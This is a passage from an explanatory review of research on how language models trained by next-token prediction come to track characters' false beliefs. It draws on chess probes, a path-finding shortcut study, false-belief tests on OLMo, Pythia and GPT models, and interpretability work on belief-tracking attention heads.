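| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
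|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% wins | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% wins | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The network won few of the games with random openings, but adding the skill vector multiplied its win rate by 2.6, so it was capable of better play. Karvonen suggests that the random openings resembled the play of weak players, so the network predicted weak moves to match. The skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill.

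This is good evidence for both of Andreas's claims, because the network inferred something about the authors from the text and the inference affected what it wrote. But skill is an author cue like the one in the calculation, because it stays the same throughout the game and affects nearly every move. Karvonen didn't test whether the network represented a player's plans, or a threat the player had overlooked, which would be closer to a false belief.

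Two chess studies examine how a network uses a skill level it is given. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, which predicts human moves and receives the players' ratings as an input. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) raised the stated rating in 18 steps and looked at forks, moves that attack two pieces at once. At every step, the processing behind these moves shifted to deeper layers of the network, even when the move stayed the same. A skill level may therefore change how a network arrives at a move, as well as which move it picks. The researchers supplied the rating in both studies, so neither shows that a network can infer skill.

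In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) directly tested something close to the factor $p(z \mid c)$. They trained small transformers on sequences from sources with a few hidden states and calculated the probabilities an ideal predictor would assign to those states after each token. These "belief states" are the predictor's own probabilities, not a character's beliefs.

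An ideal predictor sometimes has to keep information that doesn't affect its prediction of the next token. Imagine a source that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After "0 1", the next digit is random and the one after it must be 0. After "1 0", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it has a 75% chance of being 1. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities could not distinguish the two cases.

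Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a source with 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$), and matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). A network can thus learn to represent information about a hidden state before that information affects its next prediction. The same could apply to a character's false belief that matters only several pages later, though a person's state of mind is far more complicated than this source.

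### A path that training did not find

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe a task with an easy solution that would lower the loss but that next-token training misses. They accept that every distribution of text has a next-token predictor that matches it, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. But they point out that this defence of next-token prediction concerns only what a network could represent, and leaves open whether training will produce that predictor.

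In their task, several separate paths lead from a starting point, and only one ends at the goal. The prompt lists the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the network has to write out the correct path. For example, the links might be 7→3, 12→8, 3→5 and 7→12, with 7 as the start and 8 as the goal. Working backwards is easy. Only 12 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 12, so the answer is 7, 12, 8.

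During training, though, the network sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. Given 12, it can find 8 by looking up the link that starts with 12, without considering the goal. On a longer path, this lookup works for every point except the first one after the start. Once the network has learned the lookup, only that point is left to teach it the backward search. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is too little, because a search with even one wrong step does no better than a guess. They call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

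The networks fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new examples of the same shape, they picked the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. This happened with transformers trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a different type of network. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, even when it led to the wrong place.

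Two changes to the training show that the networks could learn more than they had. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the path backwards from the goal, even networks trained from scratch learned the task. Hiding the earlier part of the answer during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the networks then couldn't fit even the training examples.

The reward for solving this task is large. With two paths, a network that guesses loses one bit per example. Over a five-point answer, that averages 0.2 bits per point, about 38,000 times the invented figure for tracking false beliefs. So we can't tell from the size of a reward alone whether training will find the solution, because a shortcut can remove most of the training signal needed to reach it.

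Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, also found that networks trained on next tokens stayed at 50% accuracy with two paths, however much data they had. Networks trained to predict one additional token reached 100%. Huang and colleagues then replaced the separate paths with a tree that branches at every point, so that the lookup no longer works. Next-token training began to succeed, and it improved with more data and larger networks. Predicting several tokens ahead still worked better in most settings, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

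They trace the rest to how the network's layers learn. Next-token training mixes together the learning signals for different layers, whereas predicting further ahead gives the first layer a separate signal that trains it to attend to the goal. The advantage varies a lot by task. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token prediction to 87% with seven-token prediction, but on an arithmetic puzzle it rose only from 60% to 65%.

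Predicting more tokens isn't a complete remedy. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), networks that predicted four tokens ahead still failed with five paths of five points. Only a network that learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved that version. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that the extra token-level objectives it compared made networks worse at predicting the next token. Some developers have adopted multi-token prediction anyway, including DeepSeek for its V3 model, so "next-word prediction" no longer exactly describes how every leading model learns.

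Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models and leave open whether the failure affects ordinary text, but they suspect that it affects fiction. In their example, Bob attacks his friend Alex and fails, then later reveals that he is a double agent who attacked on the Evil King's orders and failed on purpose. When a network in training has to predict this explanation, it has already seen the attack and the start of the confession, so simple deduction is enough. It may never learn that the author had to plan Bob's motive before writing the attack. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that such a network would write arbitrary twists and then force explanations onto them. The comparison with the path task is imperfect, because the prompt there contains everything needed to find the answer, while the opening of a story may give no hint of Bob's motive.

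False-belief stories like Sally's don't require this kind of planning, because the text gives all the clues before the network has to predict where Sally will look. But shortcuts can still reduce what it learns. Once the text has said that Sally looks in the basket, the network can predict later mentions of the basket by copying, so only the first mention trains it to keep track of what she saw. If Huang and colleagues' results with trees carry over, how much a network learns from stories will depend heavily on how often the training text contains choices it can't predict by copying.

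## False-belief tests on models during and after pretraining

Some developers publish saved copies of their models from different points in training, so researchers can track a model's false-belief scores as it learns from more text. Copies from the pretraining stage have learned only by predicting the next token, so they are better evidence about next-word prediction than finished assistants. But the dispute over false-belief tests began with commercial models, and nobody outside the company had such copies of them.

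### The dispute over OpenAI's models

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave a series of OpenAI models new stories of two classic types. In one type, somebody moves an object while a character is away, as in the story about Sally. In the other, a container has the wrong label. *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) lists the scores from the first version of this work. The base model of GPT-3 got 40%. A version fine-tuned to follow instructions got 70%, and two later models trained with reinforcement learning, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, got 90% and 95%.

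*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for the version Kosinski published in 2024, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children do. According to Hu and colleagues, Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged by itself in language models or the classic tests don't measure it.

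In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed two of the stories in eight ways. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate in the original version. But it still gave "chocolate" a probability of 98% when the story said that Sam couldn't read, and 97% when a friend had already told her about the popcorn and she believed the friend. It gave "chocolate" 87% even when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

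In the other story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away. Ullman had both men come back and asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself. GPT-3.5 continued "Mark thinks that the cat is in the" with "basket" 99% of the time, but the probability of "basket" was only 54% after "Mark will look for the cat in the". The story is slightly confusing, because it also says that neither man knows what happened while they were away. But later studies also found errors about the character who moved the object and a strong effect of the word "thinks".

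Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score, because a model that had learned a general method would handle small changes to a story. In a reply quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski said that Ullman had picked two of the forty tasks and written eight true-belief stories that GPT-3.5 failed. The sample was small, but in every failure the model attributed a false belief to someone who had every reason to know the truth.

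Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested 15 models on six tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*. According to Jones and colleagues' summary, none did well consistently, and small changes like Ullman's made all of them fail. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered Ullman's story about the transparent bag step by step in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They concluded that models often fail it because they don't infer that a person who can see into the bag will recognise what is in it.

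Neither side could conclude much about learning through prediction. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind had appeared as a by-product of language training, yet the only base model in the series scored lowest, and scores rose with each kind of post-training. The models may also have differed in other ways that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, and no one could check whether the training text contained similar stories.

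### The 192-passage test

Several groups have since used the same test on open models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. Sean Trott, Cameron Jones and colleagues wrote the test in 2023. In one of its 12 stories, David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David stores it in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is out, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to chill it. David then comes back to fetch it.

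Each story has 16 versions, which differ in four ways:

- David is away when Marta moves the wine, or he watches her do it.
- The last sentence begins "David thinks the wine is in the", or it describes an action, such as "David goes to get the wine from the" or "David looks for the wine in the".
- The garage comes first in the passage, or the fridge does.
- The garage is the last location the passage mentions, or the fridge is.

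Every passage mentions both locations twice. The researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives to the two locations as the next word:

$$\text{log odds} = \log p(\text{garage}) - \log p(\text{fridge})$$

A positive value means the model favours the original location. The value should be positive if David was away and negative if he watched.

Simple habits give scores like these:

| Habit | Away, "thinks" | Away, "looks for" | Watched, "thinks" | Watched, "looks for" | Average |
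|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the original location | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always the new location | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The location mentioned last | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Original after "thinks", otherwise new | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A model that ignores what David saw will average 50% across the passages. To do better, it has to use the part of the story that says whether David was there. It might still use that information crudely, for instance by linking the word "watches" to the new location.

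The human comparison comes from 1,156 people who each read one passage and then, on a new page, completed its last sentence with one word. The researchers also asked where the object had been at the start and at the end, and excluded 513 people who got either question wrong. After a few other exclusions, 613 remained, and 83% of them completed the sentence correctly. Jones and colleagues point out that this filtering could overstate how well people do. But people couldn't look back at the passage, while a model can use all of it as it answers.

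Jones and colleagues ran the false-belief test on five versions of GPT-3. The four base models scored between 46% and about 60%, with the largest doing best. The version fine-tuned to follow instructions reached 74%. GPT-3 differed from people much more on some of their other tests. In one, somebody remarks that it is cold in a room where the heater is broken. The remark is probably a complaint if the speaker knows the heater is broken, but otherwise it may be a request to turn the heater on. GPT-3 treated every such remark as a request, whatever the speaker knew. But it scored higher than the average person, 62% against 46%, on questions about what the characters in a Hemingway story were thinking and feeling.

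### Results from 41 open models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the 192 passages to 41 open models from five families, including base and instruction-tuned versions. They first tested whether each model was sensitive to what the character knew, meaning that its log odds shifted when the character had watched the move. Fourteen models were sensitive, and all of them shifted in the right direction.

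A model can be sensitive in this sense and still get half the passages wrong. Suppose it favours the garage by 9 to 1 when David was away and by 3 to 1 when he watched. It has clearly picked up something about what David saw, but it chooses the garage both times. That is partly why average accuracy across all 41 models was only 56.4%.

The best model accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people, and came from versions of OLMo 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from the same developers as Olmo 3. The base model did about as well as the instruction-tuned versions, so post-training accounts for little of the best result, unlike in the GPT-3 series.

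Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. But the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did worse than the 13-billion one in this study, and the best of the larger models that Trott and colleagues tested separately, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, got 73.4%. We therefore can't conclude from the trend that a model ten times larger than OLMo 2 13B will match people.

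They also used the models to test whether the statistics of language could explain how people answer. If so, adding whether the character had seen the move should not improve a prediction of people's answers that already uses a model's log odds for the passage. It improved the prediction for every model. Whether the character had seen the move also affected people's answers more than it affected any model's.

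### When the ability appears during pretraining

Testing a finished base model doesn't show when or in what order it learned things. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, therefore ran the false-belief test on checkpoints saved during the training of two model families. The OLMo 2 models had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens. The Pythia models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters but were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

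Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite being trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. Pythia 12B is nearly as large as OLMo 2 13B, so size alone isn't enough to produce the improvement. Nor is a large amount of text, since the smallest OLMo 2 didn't improve. The two families were also trained on different text, so the amount of text may not fully explain the gap between them.

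*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) compared when false-belief performance and grammar emerge during pretraining. OLMo 2 7B scored above 80% on a standard grammar test within its first 25 billion tokens. Its false-belief scores took at least 300 billion tokens to settle above chance, which is roughly as many as Pythia was trained on in total. One would expect this order from next-word prediction, because grammar helps to predict nearly every sentence, while tracking a character's mistaken belief helps with very few.

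These gains don't come from instruction data mixed into the later part of base training, which is a worry with recent models. OLMo 2's midtraining stage includes such data, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no clear difference in scores between the start and end of that stage. They also searched the training data for the 192 passages and found no copies. The data included links to the web pages that host the passages, but its copies of those pages didn't contain the stories. However, OLMo 2 was very likely trained on other stories with the same plot as Sally's, and its developers would have to remove all of those from the corpus to measure their effect.

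### Knowing the facts of the scene

To predict where David will look, a model needs to track where the wine was and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues tested this by replacing the last sentence of each passage with one about the facts. The model had to complete some of these sentences with a location, as in "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the", and others with a person, as in "The person who moved the shovel to the van was".

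OLMo 2 13B learned to complete the sentences about locations before it learned to predict what characters believed, and it ended up more accurate on the locations. It also learned to name the person who had moved the object. It therefore learned the facts before the beliefs, which is the order we would expect if a model works out beliefs from facts.

But the model couldn't identify who had put the object in its original place. Throughout pretraining, it favored the person who later moved the object. In the wine story, it chose Marta as the person who had stored the wine in the garage, although David had. The result was the same when Rivière and colleagues used nearly identical sentences for both questions. This is strange because the model predicted David's beliefs best, and his belief is false because he put the wine in the garage and didn't see Marta move it.

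They also asked about Marta's beliefs by changing only the name in the last sentence. Marta moved the wine, so the correct answer is always the fridge. By the end of the main stage of pretraining, OLMo 2 13B favoured the garage after "Marta thinks". David's absence pushed its answer about Marta towards the garage too.

These errors matter beyond their effect on the score, because a model that represents what each character believes should answer differently about David and Marta. OLMo 2 13B seems instead to have learned something closer to "somebody in this story is wrong about the wine" and to apply it to whoever the last sentence names. GPT-3.5 made the same kind of mistake about Mark and the cat. Such a model has a state that changes with a character's belief but isn't tied to the right character.

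### What "thinks" does to the answer

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models from six families and found that larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. Young children, by contrast, find true beliefs easier. Adults do slightly worse on the true-belief passages, but the gap is much smaller than it is for the models.

The reason is largely the word "thinks". These are the scores of the OLMo 2 base models at the end of the main stage of pretraining, with 48 passages behind each percentage:

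| OLMo 2 model | Away, "thinks" | Away, "looks for" | Watched, "thinks" | Watched, "looks for" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29% | 25% | 75% | 77% |
| 7B | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% |
| 13B | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |
| 32B | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% |

The 13-billion-parameter model does excellently on false beliefs when the test sentence uses "thinks". But when David watched the wine being moved, the model still predicted four times out of five that he would think it was in the garage. When the sentence described where he would look, the model usually predicted the fridge.

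Rivière and colleagues averaged scores over all of pretraining and found that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models were above chance on false beliefs with "thinks" but well below chance without it. By the end of pretraining, the 13-billion model had risen to slightly above chance without "thinks". The rise was sudden and coincided with a collapse in the model's accuracy on true beliefs with "thinks". Both changes would be expected if the model had simply become more likely to name the original location.

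To separate this general tendency from belief tracking, one can work out from the table how often each model chose the original location:

| OLMo 2 model | Increase when David was away instead of watching | Increase when the sentence used "thinks" |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3 points | 3 points |
| 7B | 15 points | 42 points |
| 13B | 28 points | 55 points |
| 32B | 46 points | 27 points |

The middle column averages over the two wordings, and the last column averages over whether David was away or watching. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the word "thinks" had about two to three times as much influence as what David had seen. In the 32-billion-parameter model, what he had seen mattered more. So larger models got better at using the character's knowledge, even though their scores on true beliefs fell.

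These results come from only 12 stories and one model of each size, so the exact numbers warrant some caution. The ranking of the two largest models is also uncertain. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' figures, the 32-billion-parameter model scores well above the 13-billion one overall, 73% to 64%, while Trott and colleagues found that the 13-billion one scored higher. The two groups calculated word probabilities slightly differently and tested the models at different stages of training.

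### Why a model might learn this from ordinary text

English speakers rarely say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" if they know that Bo did go. They would say "Alex knows" or simply that Bo went. "Thinks" therefore suggests that Alex may be wrong, and a model trained on millions of such sentences will learn to predict a mistaken belief after "thinks".

Trott and colleagues reanalyzed the human answers and found that people, too, chose the original location more often after "thinks". The size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. Language statistics could therefore account for all of this effect in people, but not for how strongly people respond to what the character saw.

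For this reason, a model that answers "garage" after "thinks" has not necessarily failed to understand minds. The test is about a character's belief, but a base model predicts what the author will write. An author who has just described David watching the move has little reason to add that David thinks the wine is in the fridge, so a sentence that begins "David thinks" may be leading to something unexpected. The model's prediction of what the author will write can then conflict with what the story implies about David's belief. A person who treats the sentence as a quiz question can at least partly ignore that hint.

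The association between "thinks" and error can't be the whole explanation, though, because whether David had watched the move still mattered when the sentence contained "thinks". OLMo 2 32B named the original location in 98% of answers when he hadn't watched and 65% when he had.

False-belief passages without the verb "thinks" measure belief tracking better, because neither the verb nor the object's real location points to the right answer. Before any post-training, OLMo 2 32B got 83% of these passages right, and 75% of the matching true-belief passages. A bias towards one location can't produce both scores. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that next-word prediction can teach a model to use what a character has seen. But Rivière and colleagues didn't test the 32-billion-parameter model, so their results don't show whether it also confuses the beliefs of the person who moved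 the object with those of the person who was away.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the role of "thinks" by intervening inside OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a post-trained model, much as Karvonen did with chess players' skill. For each pair of passages that differed only in "thinks" and an action phrase, they took the difference between the model's activations at the last token, then averaged these differences to get a "think vector". They built each story's vector from the other eleven stories so that the story's own details could not affect it.

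Adding the vector to passages without "thinks" made the model behave as if the word were there, so it got more false-belief passages right but more true-belief passages wrong. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect on those passages, and it also improved results on true-belief passages that contained "thinks". The effect was strongest in the middle layers, around the tenth to the twelfth.

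So the influence of "thinks" helps cause the pattern and carries over between stories. The experiment doesn't establish what the vector represents. It could be the idea that the person is mistaken, or just a preference for whichever location came first in time, since both would move the answers in the same direction.

### Post-training as a pressure to cooperate

In a 2023 study, Max van Duijn and colleagues suggested why post-training might improve theory of mind. People learn to keep track of what others know because communication depends on it. Listeners reward speakers who take their knowledge into account and avoid those who never do. Developers similarly reward an assistant for replies that meet the user's needs and penalise those that miss the point. If the comparison is right, models trained this way should do better on false-belief tests.

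Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions or to reason step by step. Both kinds of post-training raised overall accuracy. Instruction training partly repaired the base models' weakness on false-belief items that lacked the verb "thinks", while reasoning training made that weakness worse and also lowered scores on true beliefs, so the reasoning models depended on the verb even more.

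The effects also varied within the OLMo 2 family. Most of the gain on false beliefs came from supervised fine-tuning and from training on pairs of better and worse responses. The gain was smallest for the 32-billion-parameter model, whose scores on true beliefs fell sharply after post-training. Rivière and colleagues found the clearest benefit in the 13-billion-parameter model, on false-belief items that did not use the word "thinks", but its bias after "thinks" remained.

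Trott and colleagues found no reliable effect of instruction training across their 41 models once they had taken size into account. Because completing a sentence might be an unfair task for models that had learned to answer questions, they also asked those models direct questions. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models didn't improve.

This only weakly supports the idea of cooperative pressure. If post-training taught models to track what others know, the models should improve on both true and false beliefs, with either wording. The hypothesis predicts the gain on false beliefs without "thinks", but not the losses elsewhere.

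The test may also miss the benefit of training a model to cooperate with users. Cooperation gives the model practice in modelling a partner, but the 192 passages test whether it can track the beliefs of a character in a story. A model could get better at noticing what its user has misunderstood without getting better at these stories. The scoring puts reasoning models at a particular disadvantage because it measures the probability of the next word before the model has written any reasoning. We therefore can't infer from their low scores how they would do in normal use.

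### What the scores of current models can show

The LUDIUS scores show that the best current models do much better than GPT-3 did. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 also matched people in one strategic game and beat them in another.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) says leading models perform about as well as people across a range of theory-of-mind tests, though the studies it cites for this are from 2023 and 2024. It also concludes that the early claims that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously didn't hold up when models were tested on deliberately difficult stories. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, scored slightly above chance on stories found by a program that searches for difficult ones.

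Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2026 comparison on three sets of theory-of-mind questions, in which models tended to become less accurate as their chains of thought grew longer. Making OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reason harder lowered their scores, and limiting the length of the reasoning usually restored them. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

None of these scores measures the contribution of next-word prediction alone, because all the models had also been through post-training. Many also write a chain of thought before answering, so part of their success may come from working through the story in steps, a skill developers train directly. Commercial products may also add hidden instructions and outside tools.

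A high score may also reflect training on this kind of test. Sally's story, Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's changes to them have all been public for years, and a developer can easily generate thousands of similar stories. Fine-tuning on difficult stories that GPT-4o had failed raised accuracy by about 27 points. Outsiders can't rule out such training without seeing the data.

Success on these tests can't all be attributed to post-training either. OLMo 2 32B already predicted most false beliefs correctly at the end of its main pretraining stage, and later training changed that little. To find out whether the same is true of a leading commercial model, its developer would have to test copies saved before post-training, using both wordings, true as well as false beliefs, and questions about Marta as well as David.

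## How trained networks keep track of a character's belief

OLMo 2 32B's scores suggest that it uses what a character has seen, but we can't tell from them how it does so. It could give the same answers by representing David's belief about the wine or just by linking the word "watches" to the new location. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which it does.

### Reading activity and swapping it

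A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The network's activity is the set of numbers it computes for a particular text.

Researchers can read information out of this activity with a probe, as Karvonen did with chess positions. A probe can show that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. A complicated probe might even compute the answer itself, as van Duijn and colleagues warn, so researchers usually prefer simple linear probes.

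To find out what the network uses, researchers run it on two slightly different stories and copy the activity at one point from the second run into the first. If the answer changes as they predicted, this is evidence that the copied activity carried the information they were looking for. Adding a fixed vector, as in the "think" vector experiment, is a cruder test because it pushes the activity in the same direction whatever the story is.

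### Separate traces of beliefs and facts

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both probes and added vectors. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" followed each story. For every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct, the researchers trained one probe to tell whether the statement was true and another to tell whether Noor believed it.

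Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most carried none about Noor's belief, as expected of heads that encode only the facts, since the facts match her belief in one version and contradict it in the other. But for a small group of heads in the middle layers, the probes predicted her belief correctly more than 80% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activity of the most informative heads in the direction that the probes associated with "Noor believes this, but it is false". They did the same with another small model, DeepSeek-7B:

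| Model | False beliefs correct | True beliefs correct | Both versions of a story correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% → 66% | 95% → 85% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% → 74% | 73% → 63% | 37% → 38% |

The correct answers to the two versions differ, so a model can't get both right without using information about whether Noor saw the swap. The push is the same for both versions, so it can't supply that information. Mistral must therefore already have had the information in many stories, but a bias towards the facts had kept it from affecting the answer. In DeepSeek, the push mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

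The direction found with questions about beliefs also improved answers to questions about actions. It raised Mistral's accuracy in predicting what a character with a false belief would do from 30% to 40%, while pushing in random directions had almost no effect.

According to Van Duijn and colleagues, a follow-up by Matteo Bortoletto and others found that probes decoded characters' beliefs more reliably in larger and instruction-tuned models. Rewording the prompt disturbed the representations of characters' beliefs much more than the representation of the facts. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) studied models that also process video and found attention heads that encode a character's belief.

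### One story through Llama-3-70B-Instruct

Zhu and colleagues showed where a model holds information about beliefs, but not how it gets from the story to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that process in the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their example, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the prompt's instructions, characters know only what they do or observe, and the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container.

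Suppose the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The model gets to "beer" in four steps:

1. **Numbering.** In layers 20 to 34, the activity at each name and container carries its order of appearance. Bob is the first character and the bottle is the first object, while Carla and the cup are the second of each.
2. **Binding.** By layers 33 to 38, the activity at "beer" carries the label "first character, first object", along with the drink's own number, "first drink". The activity at "coffee" carries the corresponding labels for Carla, the cup and the second drink.
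3. **Finding the right drink.** The question mentions Bob and the bottle, and their numbers reach the last token of the prompt by layer 34. There, attention matches them to the label at "beer" and brings back "first drink".
4. **Fetching the word.** Through layer 52, the last token carries "first drink" but not yet "beer". Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this number to find the drink and copy the word itself.

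Prakash and colleagues call the third and fourth steps lookbacks. They work like a cloakroom, where the attendant finds a coat by matching the number on it to the owner's copy. If the question is about Bob and the cup, the label "first character, second object" matches neither drink, and the correct answer is "unknown".

One of their swaps shows that the model uses the drink's number before it retrieves the word. In the original story, the correct answer to what Carla believes the cup contains is "coffee", the second drink. In another story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the activity at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories they tried. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes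 sense if the copied activity represented "the first drink", which is tea in the story it came from and beer in the story it was copied into.

They tested the binding step by reversing the order of the two sentences about the drinks. The activity at "beer" then encodes a link to the second character and the second object. When they copied the activity at both "beer" and "coffee" into the original story, the answer changed to the other drink, even though the words had not moved.

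Prakash and colleagues also suggest why training would produce lookbacks. A network processes a story without access to what comes next, so it helps to label information so that it is easy to find later. The same applies to a novel, where any character might speak or act on the next page.

### When one character can see another

This first kind of story is a weak test of belief tracking. Nothing changes after a character forms a belief about it, so Bob may lack a belief about the cup but never has a false one. The answer would also still be "beer" if the question were what Bob had put in the bottle, so the model might just be keeping a record of who did what.

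Prakash and colleagues therefore added sentences saying that Bob could observe Carla's actions but that she couldn't observe his. Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee, although he never touched it. To see how the model used this information, they copied activity from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which neither could. Copying it at the sentences about who could see whom changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink only in layers 10 to 23. Copying it at the question worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, they had to copy the activity in both places.

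A third lookback would produce this result, because the label in one place has to match its copy in the other. The information this lookback retrieves is less clear. Prakash and colleagues think it is Carla's number, which would let the model use her actions to answer a question about Bob.

The researchers found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, the collection that includes the story about Noor, and whose characters do have false beliefs. The model seemed to use similar lookbacks in similar layers, but it stored the information in different directions of its activity. So it may have learned the same procedure more than once, rather than learning one procedure that it applies everywhere.

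With three characters, all three models could still answer correctly when nobody saw anyone else, but none reliably handled stories that said who could see whom. The swaps also used only stories the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain its mistakes. OLMo 2 13B did poorly on the restaurant stories too. In the tests by Rivière and colleagues, David's ignorance had affected its answers about Marta. Its instruction-tuned version got 52% of the restaurant stories right when they didn't say who could see whom and 36% when they did.

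### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues asked whether the components behind false-belief answers are specific to beliefs. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gave it three tasks with the same structure:

| Task | The record is out of date | The record is up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice sees Bob move the truck |
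| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it | The photographer takes the picture afterwards |
| Python | `b` is a copy of the list `a`, and the program then changes `a` | `b` is another name for the same list, so it changes too |

The questions are where Alice would look for the truck, where the photograph shows it, and what `b` now contains. The Python task involves no people and hardly any natural language.

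Each of the model's 1,920 attention heads was tested by replacing its output at the last token with its output from a matching prompt and measuring how far this moved the log odds between the two possible answers. Heads in layers 29 to 35 had the largest effect when the prompts differed in whether the record was out of date, and heads in layers 36 to 46 when they differed in which answer was right. When the prompts differed in both ways, the sum of the two separate effects predicted each head's effect almost perfectly ($r = 0.98$). The earlier heads therefore seem to detect that a record no longer matches the world, and the later heads seem to retrieve the answer.

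Mostly the same heads detected the mismatch in all three tasks. Their effects in the belief task correlated at 0.76 with their effects in the photograph task and at 0.87 with those in the Python task.

These heads might still do something different in each task, so Sahin and colleagues tried moving the signal from one task to another. They chose 22 heads that mattered for beliefs and calculated, for each task, how the heads' activity differed between out-of-date and up-to-date records. When applied to belief stories, the difference from belief stories moved the log odds by 20.9, the one from photographs by 23.2, and the one from Python by 15.6. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The difference from belief stories had 68% as much effect on photographs as the photographs' own difference, and only 36% as much effect on Python as Python's own. So the tasks share a signal, but the network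 doesn't handle it identically in each.

The signal also affects which location the model attends to. In false-belief stories, the retrieving heads normally gave the old location 11.5% of their attention and the new one 3.5%. When the researchers removed the signal, the new location got more. But accuracy on false beliefs fell only from 97% to 94%, so something else in the network must also support those answers. Adding the signal to true-belief stories lowered accuracy much more, from 93% to 64%.

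Sahin and colleagues suggest that their signal and the lookbacks are parts of one process. The signal would determine whether the model needs the old value or the current one, and a lookback would fetch that value. They haven't tested the two together.

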